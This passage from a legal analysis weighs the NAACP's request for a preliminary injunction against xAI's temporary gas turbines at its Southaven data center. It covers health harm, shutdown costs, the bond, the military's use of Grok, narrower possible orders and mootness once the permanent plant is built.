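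In a declaration, the NAACP's public health expert, Suh, connects these fears to medical research linking even short-term increases in exposure to more hospital admissions for heart failure, stroke and respiratory disease, and to more premature deaths. This helps the NAACP answer the objection that a few more months of pollution would make little difference.

xAI disputes the harm. In its October brief, as Bot Mutiny reported, the company said that air monitoring and expert modeling show that the turbines have not caused violations of air quality standards and will not cause any. It also pointed out that the Southaven and Memphis area officially meets the federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles.

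Both sides' experts could be right. As Suh maintains, more pollution can raise the risk of disease even in air that meets the standards. The NAACP cites a federal judge's finding, in a case against the utility Ameren, that any increase in fine particles raises the risk of death for people who breathe them. But if every increase counted as irreparable harm, this part of the test would hardly limit injunctions against polluters. Judge Brown would probably want to know how much the turbines add to pollution at the members' homes, and xAI's modeling might be more useful for that than the area's official status.

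The members' fears may also carry less weight here than they did on standing. In *Laidlaw*, reasonable concern about pollution was enough to let people sue, but *Winter* requires them to show that harm is likely. The NAACP quotes the Supreme Court's remark in *Amoco v. Village of Gambell* (1987) that money can seldom remedy environmental injury, but the Court refused an injunction there because it thought oil exploration off Alaska was unlikely to cause such injury.

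A 2008 Seventh Circuit decision supports the NAACP better. The court upheld an injunction the Sierra Club had won against a planned Illinois coal plant that lacked a valid permit, and found that the plant's future pollution would irreparably harm a Sierra Club member. But the plant had not been built yet, so no one depended on its electricity.

### What a shutdown would cost

xAI says that many people depend on the Southaven plant. In court papers that Benzinga quoted in August, it warned that "an abrupt loss of power" would inflict "catastrophic harms" on the company and hundreds of millions of users, and that Grok would "largely cease to function". By October it was also predicting billions of dollars in losses.

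The figure for losses is plausible. If all of the plant's July capacity of about 1,775 megawatts supported revenue at Cleanview's rate of $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, the total would be:

1,775 megawatts × $10 million to $12 million ≈ $18 billion to $21 billion a year

That is about $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion a month, so a two-month shutdown could cost billions. The loss would be smaller if some turbines were spare or xAI could move work to other computers.

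The NAACP replies that pollution controls are "a cost of doing business", quoting the judge in the Ameren case. It also says xAI created its own problem by building first, despite public opposition to the same practice in Memphis. Courts often give less weight to harm that a company brings on itself. xAI can fairly cite MDEQ's 2025 letter to defend the earliest turbines, but it kept adding turbines after the NAACP asked the court to stop them.

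#### Grid power and batteries

The shortage of grid power that Gaffney described explains why the company brought in turbines in 2025. It does not show how much grid power the company could get now. The judge would need to know that before deciding how many turbines the company could do without.

Batteries could not replace the plant for long, because they store electricity but do not generate it. Running at full capacity for one day, the July fleet would produce:

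1,775 megawatts × 24 hours = 42,600 megawatt-hours

A utility battery the size of a shipping container holds roughly 4 megawatt-hours, so storing one day of the turbines' output would take more than 10,000 of them. xAI would also need another source of power to recharge them. Batteries would be more useful for covering short peaks in demand, which might let the company run fewer turbines.

xAI may also have some capacity to spare. The permanent plant will have a capacity of 1,200 megawatts, about a third less than the temporary fleet had in July, and Benzinga reports that the Southaven plant should eventually supply other planned facilities as well as Colossus 2. xAI may be planning to use more grid power by then, so the comparison is only suggestive.

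#### The bond

Federal judges can require a plaintiff to post a bond before an injunction takes effect, to compensate the defendant if the order is later found to be wrong. A bond close to xAI's predicted losses would be far beyond the NAACP's means. The NAACP asked for no bond or a nominal one, and Fifth Circuit precedent allows a judge to require none.

Without a bond, though, xAI probably could not recover its losses from the NAACP if it eventually won. That is a reason for Judge Brown to be cautious about ordering a full shutdown, even if she is fairly confident about the law.

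### Military claims and the public interest

The judge must consider the public interest directly when deciding this request, so the military's use of Grok matters, though it was irrelevant to the motion to dismiss. The claims about Mississippi's economy matter for the same reason. As a party, the government can now argue both points at a hearing.

*Winter* is the government's best precedent. Senior Navy officers had explained in sworn declarations why they needed realistic sonar training, and the Supreme Court gave "great deference" to their judgment. It concluded that the Navy's needs outweighed the possible harm to whales and to the people who study and watch them.

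But the order in *Winter* restricted the Navy's own training, and the officers were describing their own work, whereas an order in Southaven would restrict a private company's power plant. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon official who signed the June declaration, can speak with authority about how much the military values Grok. He has less obvious expertise in how xAI divides its computing work among data centers, which largely determines whether a shutdown would affect the military. A hearing would let the NAACP question xAI's witnesses about that.

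The NAACP argues that Congress has already defined the public interest by requiring permits. It cites a 1986 Fifth Circuit decision that enforcing environmental laws serves the public, and another appeals court's 1981 decision that clean air can justify expensive orders.

This argument helps the NAACP but does not make an injunction automatic. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Navy was dropping bombs into the sea off Vieques, Puerto Rico, without a Clean Water Act permit. The trial judge ordered it to apply for one but let the training continue in the meantime. The Supreme Court held that the statute allowed the judge to do this. But the judge had found no significant harm to the water, and the NAACP's health evidence could lead to a different finding about the air in Southaven.

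### Orders short of a full shutdown

The NAACP asked for a complete stop, but Judge Brown can order something narrower. The main possibilities are these:

| Possible order | Benefit to the neighbors | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Add no more turbines | The plant could not grow again | The turbines already there could keep running |
| Stop turbines without catalytic controls first | A large cut in nitrogen oxides | These include the biggest turbines, so xAI would lose more power |
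| Install catalytic controls | Often over 90 percent less nitrogen oxides from each treated turbine | Installation could take much of the time the turbines have left |
| Limit running hours or total output | Less pollution, especially if the limits apply on hot days when ozone forms | The court would need data on how much power Colossus 2 uses |
| Set a faster retirement schedule | An earlier end to the pollution | The permanent plant may not be ready |
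| Test and monitor emissions | Measurements in place of estimates | Testing does not itself reduce pollution |

A ban on additional turbines would be the easiest to justify, because xAI has already agreed to remove the ones it has. It would also have done the most good in May. According to Earthjustice, the six turbines that arrived that spring would count as a major source of pollution on their own.

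Stopping the turbines that lack pollution controls first looks like the best compromise if xAI has spare capacity. An order to install controls on them would face another obstacle, because courts are more reluctant to order a company to build something before trial than to order it to stop doing something. But xAI could not easily call the technology impractical, since a permit for 15 turbines at its first Memphis data center already requires it, although those turbines are a smaller model.

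xAI's own warnings also support a gradual order, because they stress the danger of an "abrupt" loss of power. Giving xAI several weeks to rearrange its computing work would avoid part of that harm. After a trial in the Ameren case, which the NAACP cites, the judge gave the utility more than four years to install controls at a coal plant it had modified without the required permit. The utility could keep running the plant in the meantime.

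xAI is already removing turbines under MDEQ's July order. Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, reported that the company described the removal as rapid. Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, gave the company's own timetable as a year. It had shut off 11 turbines by August 31, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026). Six weeks later xAI put the number at "nearly a dozen", so it had apparently removed few or none in between. If the number was still 11, 58 of the 69 turbines remained.

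Judge Brown could put MDEQ's schedule into a federal order with earlier deadlines. xAI would then need her permission to extend a deadline, and she could hold the company in contempt for missing one.

### What the permanent plant would change

The permanent plant could make the request for an injunction unnecessary. Mississippi Today, citing court documents, reported in June that xAI expected to finish it early in 2027. Under MDEQ's order, most of the temporary turbines must stop by April and the last by July 14. An injunction in January would therefore stop many of them only about three months sooner. But supply problems have already delayed the permanent turbines, and xAI could ask for more time if there are further delays.

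Once the temporary turbines are gone, Judge Brown may find the request to stop them moot, because an order would have no practical effect. That would not automatically end the claim for penalties. *Gwaltney* would not block that claim, because the turbines were still running when the NAACP sued, and under Mississippi's rules a later permit does not erase liability for building without one.

xAI could still argue that removing the turbines ends the penalty claim too. In *Laidlaw*, the polluter closed its plant during the appeals. The Supreme Court said that the closure could end the case only if it was "absolutely clear" that the violations could not reasonably be expected to happen again, and left the lower courts to decide whether it was.

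That would be hard for xAI to show, because it has already used unpermitted temporary turbines at two sites. It has also announced another data center near the plant. If the 1,200-megawatt permanent plant could not power everything, xAI would have a reason to bring in portable turbines again. MDEQ's order is some protection against that at this site, but it does not determine what xAI would do elsewhere.

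Without an injunction, the possible penalty also keeps growing. If a single violation ran from August 1, 2025, until the last turbine's deadline on July 14, 2027, it would last 712 days and carry a maximum penalty of about $88.6 million.
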